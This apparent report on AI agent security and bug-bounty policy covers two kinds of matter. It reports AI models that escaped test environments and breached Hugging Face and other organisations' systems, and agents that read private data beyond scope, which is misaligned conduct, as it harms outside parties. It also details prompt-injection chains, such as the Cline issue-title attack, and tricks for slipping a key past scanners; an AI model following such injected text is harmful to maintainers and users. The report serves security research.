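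Anthropic's first fix was also narrow. Guan pointed out that Linux exposes environment variables as files too, so blocking one command left other ways to read them. In January 2026, another researcher used such a file to steal credentials from a related Anthropic tool, Claude Code Action. Anthropic responded by removing keys from the environment of the commands Claude runs. In April, Microsoft found that this protection didn't cover Claude's file-reading tool, which could still open the file. Microsoft got Claude to leave out the first few characters of the key so that neither the model nor GitHub's scanner would detect it. Anthropic blocked access to the file on 5 May, about half a year after paying Guan.

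### From an issue title to a published package

Cline is an open-source coding agent that developers install as a code editor extension or a command-line program. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a workflow in which Claude sorted incoming issues. Any GitHub user could trigger the workflow, and Claude could run shell commands in it.

The security researcher Adnan Khan noticed this within days. Khan's *Clinejection* (2026) explains how one issue title could lead to the publishing keys:

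1. The workflow copied the title into Claude's prompt. The title claimed that Claude had to install a helper tool before continuing.
2. Claude installed it. The package came from an attacker's copy of Cline's repository, and its installation script ran before Claude had any chance to inspect it.
3. The script couldn't change Cline's code, because the workflow had only read access to it. But it could write to the cache, a store of downloaded files that all of a repository's workflows can share. GitHub deletes old entries once a cache exceeds 10 GB, so the script could fill it with junk and then save malicious files under the names of the deleted ones.
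4. At about 2 a.m. UTC, the nightly release workflow loaded those files and ran them. That workflow held the publishing keys.

The keys were for nightly test versions, but they could also publish ordinary releases because the registries tied each key to a publisher or package rather than to a type of release.

Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026 and tried four more times to reach the company. He published it on 9 February, and Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes.

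By then somebody else had used the attack. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, recovered a deleted issue from 28 January whose title closely followed Khan's method. The account that opened it, "glthub-actions" (with an "l" in place of the first "i"), closed it five minutes later and renamed it "user error". Khan had tested the attack on a public copy of Cline's repository to avoid harming the real one, and Bargury thinks the attacker found the method there.

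During the clean-up, Cline also deleted the wrong npm key and left the stolen one active. On 10 February, Khan passed on an anonymous message whose sender claimed to have working Cline keys. Cline replied the next day that it had revoked them all. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that staff had checked an npm management page that showed no active keys, but the page didn't list the exposed one.

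On 17 February, someone used that key to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The program was unchanged, but installing it also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent that users hadn't asked for. The monitoring service StepSecurity flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared, according to the times given in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) and by Cline. The release stayed up for about eight hours.

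The first and last steps of this path are well documented, but the evidence for the middle is circumstantial. The attacker deleted the scripts, and Bargury couldn't recover them. But Khan found failed nightly releases between 31 January and 3 February with a distinctive trace of Cacheract, a tool he had published for demonstrating cache attacks. The key may have leaked some other way, though nobody has proposed one.

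An issue title typed by a stranger probably led to software running on the computers of people who, for the most part, had presumably never looked at Cline's issue page. OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), the public advisory, rates the incident "LOW". That rating is fair for what users received, since Cline found no malicious code and no stolen data, but it badly understates what the attacker could have done. The same flaw exposed the keys to Cline's editor extension, which the company had said was installed five million times, and an extension can read whatever its user can. Cline replaced those keys on 9 February and found no unauthorised release of the extension.

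Cline now describes giving a model shell access in such a workflow as "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

### What counts as "non-core" for Anthropic

Anthropic covers flaws in its GitHub Actions tools but treats them as "non-core" unless the researcher can show that they affect assets it defines as core. This rule applies to Anthropic's own repositories, so Cline was responsible for fixing its faulty workflow, even though the workflow ran an Anthropic tool.

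These flaws are arguably less serious because each project's maintainers choose who can trigger the agent, which commands it may run and which keys it receives. Cline let anyone trigger the agent, although Anthropic's documentation called this "a significant security risk".

But RyotaK's *Poisoning Claude Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic had the same setting in its own repositories and in the sample workflow it published for sorting issues. Many projects copied the sample and inherited the weakness.

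Claude Code Action was supposed to run only for people with permission to change a project's code. RyotaK's main finding was that it also let through any account that belonged to an automated GitHub app. Anybody can create such an app and use it to open an issue in a public repository. The text of that issue could then make Claude reveal the credentials for changing the code. Anthropic used the tool in the repository where it develops the tool, so an attacker could have altered Claude Code Action for every project that depends on it.

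| Report on an Anthropic tool | What an attacker could reach | Anthropic's severity score | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guan, October 2025 | Keys of projects that used the tool | 9.4 | $100 |
| RyotaK, January 2026 | Projects that used the tool, and Anthropic's own repositories | 7.8 | $4,800, including a $1,000 bonus |
| Jha, August 2026 | The input to a project's authorised run | 7.5 | Paid, amount withheld |

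Anthropic paid RyotaK about 48 times the $100 it paid Guan, even though it scored Guan's flaw higher. The payments fit the ownership of the assets better than the impact of the flaws, because only RyotaK demonstrated a danger to Anthropic's own code.

The payments may also have other explanations. RyotaK got past a check that Anthropic had promised its users, and later found ways around some of the fixes, whereas Guan attacked a tool that Anthropic said it had never hardened. The $100 also matches the documentation reward in Anthropic's May 2026 rules, although Anthropic blocked a command in response to Guan's report too. Both reports arrived before those rules, and Anthropic judges a report by the policy in force when it arrives, so the payments show how the company valued such flaws but not how it applies the non-core rule.

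Jha's *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* offers a useful comparison, a broken check that endangers only customers. A maintainer could start Claude by labelling an issue, and Claude was meant to ignore any comment posted after that. A helper who could manage labels but not change code could get around this by posting a comment, then removing the label and putting it back, because the tool used the later labelling time as the cut-off. In Jha's test, the comment contained only a false value, with no hidden instruction. Claude copied the value into a file and published the change to a test repository, as the maintainer's task required. Anthropic accepted the report under its current rules, but the article redacts the payment. A few hundred dollars would suggest that the size of a bounty depends mostly on who owns the systems at risk, while thousands would suggest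 that it depends mostly on the failure of the check.

Whatever the reason for past payments, the rule gives researchers a poor incentive. At worst, a pipeline attack puts out a malicious release that reaches people with no connection to Anthropic, but a researcher who proves this could happen still has a non-core finding. She has a stronger claim if she shows that Anthropic is exposed too, though that is little evidence of how many other people are. Anthropic could instead consider how many projects run the faulty tool with its default settings.

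### What each defence would have stopped

**Short-lived keys** limit how long a stolen key remains useful. The runner proves which workflow it is running and gets a key that soon expires. A short-lived key stolen from Cline around the start of February would have expired by the 17th. But Endor Labs' *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* suggests that Cline already had a safer publishing process, which the attacker bypassed with an old long-lived key. Adopting short-lived keys helps only if the project also revokes its old ones, as Cline has since done.

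Short-lived keys wouldn't have stopped a quick attacker. Code running inside the nightly release could presumably have requested a new key and published immediately. RyotaK stole the credentials that a runner uses to request its temporary token, and could have used them to get a new one.

**Read-only runs** can still be exploited. Cline's issue-sorting workflow couldn't change the code, but the attack worked because the workflow could write to the shared cache. Removing Claude's access to the shell would have stopped the attack at the second step. It would also have stopped Guan's attack on Claude Code Security Review as Guan carried it out, but Microsoft later got a key out of Claude Code Action with the file-reading tool. Even without a shell, an agent can leak a key if it can read the key and post a comment.

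**Limiting who can start the agent** would have blocked the attacker in the Cline case, because the attacker's account had no special rights there. It would not have protected Copilot, where a maintainer started the agent without seeing the hidden text. RyotaK and Jha both bypassed such limits.

**Separating the reading step from the publishing step** would have prevented the most damage. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes a design for agent workflows in which the agent has "zero access to secrets" and a separate stage handles its write requests. Under that design, Guan would have had no keys to steal. Cline also needed to separate the cache. It has stopped using cached files in any workflow that holds publishing keys, which would have cut the path between the third and fourth steps. Khan recommends publishing nightly versions under a different package name, so that the keys for nightly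 versions can't be used to release the ordinary package.

An attacker can still get a separated agent to propose something harmful. In one case Microsoft observed, a stranger asked an agent to add "diagnostic telemetry" to a documentation project, and the agent prepared a pull request containing an invisible image tag that would have stolen the login sessions of the site's visitors. The agent didn't need a publishing key for this as long as a maintainer or an automatic rule accepted the change.

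## Other people's systems: harm to outsiders and the limits of permission to test

An outside attacker wrote the issue title that probably led to the loss of Cline's publishing keys, but an agent can also enter a stranger's systems when no attacker has told it to. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes two such cases disclosed in July 2026. OpenAI's models left a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude entered the systems of three other organisations during tests.

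Those systems belonged to neither the vendor nor a user, so it is unclear who is accountable for the harm. It is also unclear how an outside researcher could look for such behaviour beforehand, because OpenAI and Anthropic can't authorise tests on computers they don't own.

### Harm without an attacker

Anthropic found its three incidents by reviewing past test runs. After OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July, the company checked 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. On 30 July, Anthropic reported that six runs were affected, or about one in 23,500. Companies run so many of these tests that even this low rate produced three victims.

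Cameron points out in *When AI crosses the line* that Hugging Face discovered the OpenAI breach itself. So neither company learned of its incidents from a bounty report. This isn't surprising, because bounty researchers use their own accounts to test products on sale and can't see a company's internal tests.

Cameron argues that governance should cover the whole system through which a model can act, not just the model. Anthropic's models got out of an environment that belonged to another company, so on Cameron's view that company's conduct also matters in deciding who is responsible.

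OpenAI has changed several of its safety practices and is rewriting its Preparedness Framework, its main security document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). But OpenAI can rewrite the framework again at any time, and Hugging Face has no say in it.

### The Commission and the research exemption

The European Commission can put outside pressure on AI companies through its AI Office, which has had powers to enforce the EU's AI Act since 2 August 2026. The Act requires companies that build the most powerful models to assess and limit the dangers those models pose.

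Both companies had given the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, described the requests without naming the companies. The requests cover security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. On security, the AI Office wants to know whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

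By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or be delayed until January. Officially, it had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg, adds that the Commission had asked whether the breaches affected any organisations based in the EU. A company that breaks the Act's rules can be fined up to 3% of its yearly sales.

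Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. The Act exempts research, and some lawyers say this puts both incidents outside the AI Office's authority, because both happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources disagree, saying the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

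The text of the Act offers some support to both the companies and the Commission. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, which helps OpenAI because the model that breached Hugging Face was unreleased. The same paragraph withholds the exemption from "testing in real world conditions", which helps the Commission because a test that reaches another company's live systems has met real conditions. But the Act defines such testing as a trial meant to gather data outside the laboratory, and nobody has suggested that OpenAI or Anthropic meant these tests to leave the laboratory.

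The exemption has a decent rationale. Companies run security tests partly to find out what a model can do before they sell it, and they might run fewer if every test had to satisfy a regulator. That is a reason not to regulate what happens inside the test environment, but a poor reason to ignore how well that environment is contained, because a breach does the same damage to Hugging Face whether or not the model is on sale.

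### OpenAI's clause on other harmful actions

Most bounty rules are written with an attacker in mind, but one clause in OpenAI's safety bounty doesn't require anyone to have tricked the agent. The clause covers an agentic product that "performs some potentially harmful action not listed above", provided that the report indicates "plausible and material harm".

Suppose a shopkeeper asks an OpenAI agent to find out a wholesaler's prices, which are behind a login. The agent guesses the password to an old account and reports the prices. The clause seems to cover this case, in which nobody planted an instruction and the shopkeeper never asked for a break-in.

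The two items listed above it wouldn't, because one requires text from a third-party attacker and the other concerns forbidden actions on OpenAI's own website. The requirement that an attack work at least half the time appears only in the item on attackers, so an agent that guesses passwords in one run out of twenty might still qualify. But OpenAI doesn't define "plausible", so staff could treat something that rare as less plausible.

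The clause on agents also doesn't say who has to be harmed, so harm to the wholesaler could count. OpenAI's fallback for flaws outside its categories refers to "user harm", and the user here, the shopkeeper, got what he wanted. A researcher would therefore do better to report the break-in under the clause on agents.

But the clause covers only OpenAI products. An unreleased model in an internal test is hardly a product, so the Hugging Face breach would probably have fallen outside the clause even if a bounty researcher had found it. It is less clear whether the clause covers an agent that another company builds on OpenAI's models. If the shopkeeper had used a clever prompt to get the agent to break in, OpenAI could call it a jailbreak, which the programme excludes.

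Judging by the published rules, one bounty covers some harm that involves no attacker. But bounties pay researchers for information, so the wholesaler would have to seek compensation some other way.

The researcher also has to prove her finding without a real break-in. She can build a mock version of the wholesaler's site on her own server and see whether the agent guesses the password. This harms nobody, but OpenAI could object that a made-up shop with an easy password is a poor guide to what the agent does elsewhere. She can't answer that objection by testing the agent on a real wholesaler's site, because OpenAI has no authority to permit tests on someone else's site.

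### What safe harbour can promise

Looking for flaws in a company's server often involves the same actions an intruder would take. Whether those actions break laws against unauthorised access depends largely on whether the owner gave permission, which companies give through their bounty rules. In a safe harbour clause, the company also promises not to sue.

Anthropic generally presumes that researchers who follow its guidelines are acting in good faith. However, its safe harbour, a promise not to sue, covers a good-faith effort "in our sole determination", so Anthropic decides whether the promise applies. The promise binds only Anthropic and doesn't stop a prosecutor from bringing charges or another company from suing if the researcher touched its computers. Anthropic will keep a researcher's name confidential unless the law or a court requires otherwise.

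*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Shayne Longpre and colleagues, 2024) proposed that AI companies promise not to take legal action against good-faith safety researchers and not to suspend their accounts. The second promise matters for agents because deliberately making one misbehave can look just like abuse. In its rules of May 2026, Anthropic makes the first promise but doesn't mention suspensions. HackerOne, which hosts the programme, also has a field in its records for a separate AI safe harbour. The field is empty in Anthropic's record, so it's unclear whether the company has adopted it.

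The limits of these promises matter more with agents, because an agent is useful largely for its connections to other companies' services. A researcher might want to test whether a hostile calendar entry can make ChatGPT misuse an MCP server run by a small accounting firm. OpenAI can allow her to attack ChatGPT, but it can't allow her to send hostile text to the firm's server. Its safety bounty requires anyone who tests MCP to follow the outside company's terms of service.

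So if the firm's terms forbid security testing, she can't run that test under OpenAI's programme, even though the flaw she suspects is in ChatGPT. Because the MCP standard is open, she can run her own server and check whether ChatGPT obeys the calendar entry. But that wouldn't show what a hijacked agent could do through the firm's real server, which may be what the firm's customers most need to know.

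The condition is fair to the accounting firm, which never asked to take part in OpenAI's bounty. OpenAI could still do more, for example by asking the companies in its app directory to accept limited tests from bounty researchers. On 6 November 2026 it announced a narrower arrangement with the security company Hacktron to examine whether OpenAI's systems are secure when they interact with outside services (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services*, 2026). This doesn't help independent researchers, because it involves only Hacktron.

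### Cathedral inside Anthropic's business systems

In October 2026 a security startup called Cathedral tested these limits. Former staff of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency had founded it months earlier, and investors valued it at $1.4 billion. It sells AI security tools to companies and the government. On 26 October the Washington Post published an account of Cathedral's draft report, which described how the startup's AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours.

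Cathedral was working under Anthropic's bounty programme. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* that, by Anthropic's account, Cathedral first spent days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. The 12 hours presumably exclude those days. Cathedral then turned to ordinary business software that Anthropic buys from other companies. Its agents used flaws in those tools to reach meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and Slack messages in which staff discussed Anthropic's advanced models.

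Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of sales, HR and IT systems. According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese retelling of the Post's story, the systems held some business contacts and basic user account records. Anthropic said the agents never reached customers' conversations with Claude, the code of its AI systems or its model weights. Its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. Anthropic cut off access the same day and switched off the affected tools until their vendors confirmed a fix.

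The companies disagree about what the test showed and how Cathedral ran it. Anthropic said that Cathedral overstated the implications for national security, did not fully follow the bounty rules and did not disclose everything it did inside the systems. Cathedral replied that it kept access to data to the absolute minimum, in line with best practice in security research. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, notes that nobody has independently settled the dispute.

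Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the report at the Post's request and said that the researchers had found significant problems. He thought that outside software connecting to a company's systems is a risk everywhere, but that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. That seems a fair judgement of the finding, though it doesn't settle whether Cathedral kept to the rules.

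### The known facts against the published rules

The table uses Anthropic's rules of 7 May 2026, although a later version may have applied in October.

| Anthropic's rule | What is publicly known | Did Cathedral keep to it? |
|---|---|---|
| Test only to find flaws and report them to Anthropic | Cathedral reported the flaws, but reportedly also wanted to highlight AI companies' security problems | Doubtful |
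| Exploit a flaw no further than needed to prove it | The agents reached sales, HR and IT systems | Disputed |
| Avoid reading communications or other data, unless by accident | The agents reached Slack messages, transcripts and salary details | Probably not |
| Keep no data | The draft report describes the data, but it is unclear whether Cathedral kept copies | Unknown |
| Report any accidental access to data | Anthropic says Cathedral didn't disclose all its activity | Disputed |
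| Tell no third party before Anthropic agrees in writing | Cathedral notified the software vendors, and the Post reviewed a draft report | Depends on what Anthropic had agreed to |
| Make no threats and no demands for payment | Anthropic's reported complaints include neither | Apparently yes |

Cathedral's defence fits the second rule much better than the third. A researcher who reads only three Slack messages may well have kept access to a minimum, but Anthropic's rules require her to avoid reading any, except by accident. On the public facts, the third rule is the one Cathedral most likely broke.

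The rule is hard to follow, though, because Anthropic also demands a working proof of concept and allows researchers to combine several flaws to show their impact. A company that hears only "we could have opened the salary records" may doubt it. A careful researcher would stop at the login or the list of files and ask Anthropic to confirm the rest from its own records. That would have taken Cathedral longer and made its report less striking, a real disadvantage for a young company that sells security.

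Using agents also makes "inadvertent" harder to apply. People who send agents to see how far they can get inside a company should expect them to open things, so it would be odd to call the result an accident, even if no person at Cathedral decided to open a particular message. Cathedral could have told the agents to stop before reading any content, but it is not publicly known whether it did. Anthropic's rules mention AI as a possible author of worthless reports but don't cover agents that do the testing.

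The complaint about undisclosed activity should be easier to resolve. Anthropic requires researchers to mark their requests with their HackerOne name so that its staff can tell researchers from intruders. If the agents marked their requests, the two companies could compare those requests with Cathedral's report. However, the software vendors will hold some of the records, and requests to a vendor's server may never have passed through Anthropic's systems.

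Telling the vendors was probably within Anthropic's rules. Anthropic asks researchers to keep a flaw secret until it agrees to disclosure, but promises never to restrict reports of similar flaws in other organisations' services. Telling the newspaper was less clearly allowed, since 凤凰网 doesn't report whether Anthropic had agreed to publication. It also mentions no legal threat against Cathedral, so the dispute has apparently been limited to public statements.

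The table doesn't cover the hardest question, whether Anthropic could permit the test at all. Its guidelines cover tests of "Anthropic's systems". The salary records were Anthropic's, but the flaws were in other companies' software, and perhaps on their servers. Anthropic may pay $100 when it coordinates a fix by a third party, so it evidently expects some reports about software it didn't write. But inviting a report is not the same as allowing somebody to break into the vendor's product. The vendors might have had their own bounty programmes, or terms that allowed testing, but neither company has named the vendors.

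If the vendors had given no permission, Anthropic's safe harbour couldn't have protected Cathedral from them, however carefully its agents behaved. Anthropic's customers would have been no safer if Cathedral had left those tools alone, since a criminal wouldn't have asked for permission. Companies that run bounties could narrow the gap between what researchers may test and what criminals can attack by listing the outside tools they use and which suppliers accept tests. Such a list would also help attackers choose a target, so companies might have to share it only with registered researchers.

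### OpenAI engages Cathedral

On 2 November, a week after the Post's story, OpenAI announced that it was working with Cathedral on its next internal security sprint. Cathedral's researchers would work alongside OpenAI's staff, using OpenAI's models to test the company's defences.

This is weak evidence about who was right in October, because OpenAI competes with Anthropic and can value Cathedral's skill without approving of how the firm behaved elsewhere. The terms of the work are a more useful comparison, because a company that engages its testers directly can agree with them beforehand which systems the agents may enter, what they may read and what records they must keep. Under a bounty, a stranger has to work this out from a web page. But OpenAI can't sign away its suppliers' rights either, so Cathedral would still need a supplier's consent before attacking that supplier's software.

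Three days later OpenAI released a model for this kind of work, which OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes as trained to find exploitable vulnerabilities while staying within the scope that researchers set. Such training could prevent some of the problems caused by agents reading more than they should, but it can't authorise a test that nobody has permitted. A person also still has to write the scope, and "Anthropic's systems" would leave it unclear whether an HR software company's server is included.

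## Proof, severity and payment

A researcher who has followed the rules still has to convince the company that her finding is real and that it matters. Showing that it is real is harder with agents than with ordinary software, because a hijack that worked for her may fail when the company tries it.

Companies were wary of findings that couldn't be repeated even before agents became common. Axios reported that Anthropic's 2024 jailbreak bounty wouldn't reward someone for getting a model to reveal credit card details in one specific, non-repeatable instance.

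### What ten attempts can establish

In March 2026, OpenAI began requiring a hijack to be reproducible at least 50% of the time. The announcement doesn't give a minimum number of attempts, which is an important omission.

If a researcher tries her hostile page ten times and the agent obeys it six times, that is only weak evidence that the attack passes the rule. An attack with a true success rate of 50% has a 38% chance of succeeding at least six times in ten tries, and one with a true rate of 40%, which fails the rule, still has a 17% chance. At a true rate of 50%, the chance of at least eight successes in ten tries is only about 5%, and the chance of at least 15 in 20 is about 2%, so either result is decent evidence that the attack works more often than not.

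Short tests can also mislead the company's staff. If they repeat a borderline attack, one that works 50% of the time, ten times, it has a 38% chance of succeeding fewer than five times. For an attack that works 60% of the time, the chance is about 17%.

The success rate also depends on which attempts the researcher counts. An attack that works 30% of the time has about a 15% chance of succeeding at least five times in a batch of ten. If she runs five batches and submits the best, the chance that it passes rises to 56%. This can happen without dishonesty, since people naturally adjust the wording of an attack and stop when it seems to work. A good report therefore lists every attempt made with the final wording, including failures, along with the date and the model version.

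The phrase "50% of the time" is also ambiguous, because OpenAI doesn't explain whether the researcher should repeat one request or vary it. If she types the same request in every run, such as "find the opening hours", her figure describes only that request. The page may hijack the agent far less often when a user asks it to book a table. Varying the request would make the figure more useful, though probably lower.

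### Whether half is the right threshold

The rule makes practical sense. Staff can confirm a frequent attack in a few minutes and can also tell whether a fix has worked. If an attack succeeded half the time and the fix did nothing, the chance of ten failures in a row would be about one in a thousand. For an attack that succeeds 2% of the time, staff would need 149 failures in a row to be 95% confident that the fix had worked.

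However, OpenAI's threshold is a poor measure of danger. It excludes an email that hijacks 1% of the assistants that read it, even though an attacker could send that email to 10,000 people at almost no cost and hijack about 100 of their assistants. The rule does accept an attack that works half the time but needs a maintainer to assign an issue by hand, which might reach 20 projects and succeed against ten.

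A threshold of 50% makes more sense for attacks that somebody can try only once, perhaps because a failure alerts the victim. For attacks that can be repeated freely, OpenAI could accept a lower rate and ask for more evidence. Ten successes in 200 attempts, for example, would put the true rate between about 2.5% and 9%, which is precise enough to estimate how many users are at risk.

Pogorelec describes an OpenAI effort called Defense Factory, in which engineers use the company's own models to find and reproduce vulnerabilities and to test fixes. Two hundred attempts would have been a lot of work for staff to make by hand, but if a model can make them, the best argument for a high threshold is much weaker.

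### What CVSS measures

Once staff have confirmed a finding, they rate its severity, often with CVSS. In version 3.1, half of the inputs describe how easy the flaw is to exploit: whether an attacker can reach it over a network, whether the attack depends on conditions outside the attacker's control, which privileges it requires, and whether a user has to do something. The rest describe the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, and whether it spreads beyond the flawed component. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and scores of 9.0 or above are critical.

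The inbox case, in which a restaurant's page makes a browser agent mail out a summary of the user's messages, shows how loosely these inputs fit an agent. The attacker works over the network, needs no account, and reads private data without changing any. Those inputs are easy to fill in, but the other three depend on how the person scoring understands agents. The version 3.1 formula gives these results:

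| Must the user do something? | Does success depend on outside conditions? | Does the damage spread to another component? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | 8.6 (high) |
| No | No | No | 7.5 (high) |
| Yes | No | No | 6.5 (medium) |
| Yes | Yes | No | 5.3 (medium) |

One can argue for every row. Opening a malicious page normally counts as user interaction, but here the agent opened it. The mailbox and the browser are separate services, so the damage arguably spreads, unless the agent and the accounts it controls count as a single system. CVSS 4.0 helps a little by separating passive involvement, such as ordinary browsing, from deliberate acts, such as dismissing a warning.

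Neither version has an input for how often an attack succeeds. The closest is the question about outside conditions, which has only two possible answers, so a hijack that works 90% of the time can get the same score as one that works 1% of the time. The base score also leaves out what a particular user has connected, so the same flaw gets the same base score whether the hijacked agent has access to an empty test calendar or a company's payroll.

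Some companies rate by effect instead. GitHub's *Rewards Structure*, in a version from before July 2026, lists examples for each severity level. Running commands on a production server is critical. Running code in an app on somebody's computer is high if the user does nothing, for example when copying a repository is enough to trigger it, and medium if it takes "minimal, expected user interaction". That phrase fits agents well, because an agent's maker expects users to ask it to look at repositories. OpenAI's 2024 rules started from a standard list kept by Bugcrowd and let the company adjust the rating for likelihood or impact, so a rating could take into account how often an attack succeeds.

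The company that pays the bounty usually also sets the severity rating, whatever method it uses. Anthropic has a better arrangement for flaws that its AI finds in other people's software. Its public ledger lists Claude's severity rating beside an outside firm's, so readers can see where they differ. Nothing similar exists for the reports Anthropic receives about itself, although a second opinion would be most useful there.

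### Core and non-core products

Anthropic's payments depend on whether a flaw counts as core as well as on its severity, and a non-core flaw presumably earns less than an equally severe core one. Betas and research previews are non-core for their first month, which is understandable, since new software has many bugs and the company's own staff will be finding them too. But the rule gives researchers a reason to wait. Someone who finds a serious flaw in a new agent on its twentieth day may earn more by reporting it on the thirty-second, provided that nobody else reports it first, and people will be using the agent in the meantime. PromptArmor's attack on Cowork came two days after Cowork's release, so it would have been non-core under the present rules.

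### What the programmes pay

OpenAI raised its maximum reward from $20,000 to $100,000 in 2025, as SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities* reported. The November 2026 change did more to raise rewards for ordinary findings. According to Pogorelec, the midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. A critical flaw in a core product can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000, and exceptional ones can still earn up to $100,000. Bonuses from a multiplier for good reports and a five-tier loyalty scheme can bring the total to $172,000.

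| Programme and date | Finding | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security, November 2026 | Critical flaw in a core product | $30,000 |
| OpenAI security, November 2026 | Exceptional critical flaw | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses |
| OpenAI safety, March 2026 | Hijacked agent and other safety risks | $7,500 |
| Google AI programme, October 2025 | Most serious AI flaw in a flagship product | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses |
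| Anthropic model safety, 2025 | Universal jailbreak | $25,000 |
| Anthropic public programme, May 2026 | Report that leads only to a documentation change | $100 |
| GitHub invited researchers, July 2026 | Critical flaw | $30,000 or more |
| 0DIN, 2026 | Theft of model weights | $15,000 |

The Anthropic jailbreak figure comes from *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, in which Anthropic invited researchers to attack the filters on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The $100 is the only amount Anthropic sets in the text of its public rules.

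Few researchers receive anything near the maximum reward. Quinn, in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*, looked at OpenAI's public figures a few days after the safety programme opened. That programme had rewarded two findings, at an average of $500. The security programme had rewarded 417 since its launch, and its average over the previous three months was $590.95, against a maximum at the time of $100,000. The November increase should raise that average, but most reports will presumably still concern minor flaws.

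### The price of a server and the price of a user

OpenAI's maximum payment for an exceptional security flaw is about 13 times its maximum for a hijacked agent, before bonuses. An ordinary critical flaw can earn four times the maximum for a hijacked agent. The November increase applied to the security programme, so the gap has probably widened for typical findings too.

A real payment from September 2026 complicates the comparison. The Hacker News (2026) reports that three researchers at Hacktron used Claude Opus 5 to combine two flaws, one in the software behind OpenAI's help forum and one in OpenAI's own login system. They took over the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of several OpenAI employees and reached an internal code repository in under 72 hours. They proved their access with a harmless pull request and stopped there. OpenAI fixed the problem about 14 hours after their report and paid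 $6,500.

That is $1,000 less than the most OpenAI offers for hijacking a single user's agent. The company said the award "recognizes the OpenAI-side finding, not the actions against Discourse", the maker of the forum software. This is consistent, since OpenAI is responsible for only one of the two flaws, but it means the payment didn't reflect the damage the whole attack could have done. Kanchwala (2026), in *Indian Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude To Breach OpenAI Systems*, reports that the team spent just under $3,000 on AI use, which left the three members a little over $3,500 between them. OpenAI later agreed to pay the difference on bounties from the 30 days before its November increase, but Hacktron's was paid on 1 September, too early to qualify.

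Google's top AI reward, $20,000 before bonuses, is for rogue actions against a user's account or data in a flagship product. Google listed five times as much, $100,000, for escaping Gemini's sandbox, a much smaller gap than OpenAI's. 0DIN reverses the order, paying $5,000 for injecting harmful material into the data that a model reads or produces and $2,500 for using code or tools to escape a sandbox.

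It is reasonable to pay more for server vulnerabilities, because one break-in at a vendor can expose every customer at once and few people have the skill to manage it, while a hidden paragraph that fools an agent may take an afternoon to write. Paying 13 times as much is harder to justify when the attack on the agent needs no click and anyone can put it on a popular web page, where it also reaches a great many users. The payments seem to reflect who gets hurt, since OpenAI suffers most of the harm when somebody breaks into its servers and its users suffer most of it when somebody hijacks their agents.

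### Which flaws get a CVE

Researchers often value a CVE identifier almost as much as the money, because it is a public record of what they found. OpenAI can issue these identifiers for its own products. Under its November 2025 policy (OpenAI, 2025), it generally does so for important, exploitable flaws in software it distributes for people to install, but not for flaws on its servers. Misconfigurations and extra hardening never qualify, and the policy doesn't cover jailbreaks, hallucinations and similar model behaviour.

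Codex is distributed software, so a flaw that lets it write outside the project folder can get a CVE, as one did in 2025. The flaw that let Krut obtain ChatGPT's cloud credentials was on the server, and OpenAI would generally not issue a CVE for a server flaw, even though it rated this one's severity high. The leak from ChatGPT's code container through DNS lookups was also on the server. It would be ineligible for a second reason too, because OpenAI's staff had already found it and the policy covers only flaws that outsiders discover.

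The policy doesn't name prompt injection, so a report of a hijacked browser agent may or may not qualify. As with Anthropic's public bounty, a researcher has the best chance if they show that the web page bypassed an approval prompt, because that would be a flaw in distributed software and not just model behaviour.

Leaving out server flaws makes sense if the purpose of a CVE is to tell people to update, since users of a hosted service have nothing to install. But Microsoft gave EchoLeak a CVE even though it fixed the flaw entirely on its own servers. A buyer who compared Microsoft and OpenAI by counting CVEs would be comparing their policies as much as their products. CVEs are also useful to companies that rely on ChatGPT after a flaw is fixed, because they may want to check whether an attacker could have reached their data in the months before the fix.

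### The flood of AI-written reports

In 2026 it became very easy to write something that looks like a vulnerability report, but checking one still takes an engineer's time. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* that from 1 October Google stopped accepting product vulnerabilities in its programme for open-source software, which includes the programming language Go. Google blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid", and promised an update in the first quarter of 2027. Researchers can still submit to some of its other programmes, and the change does not affect reports submitted before October.

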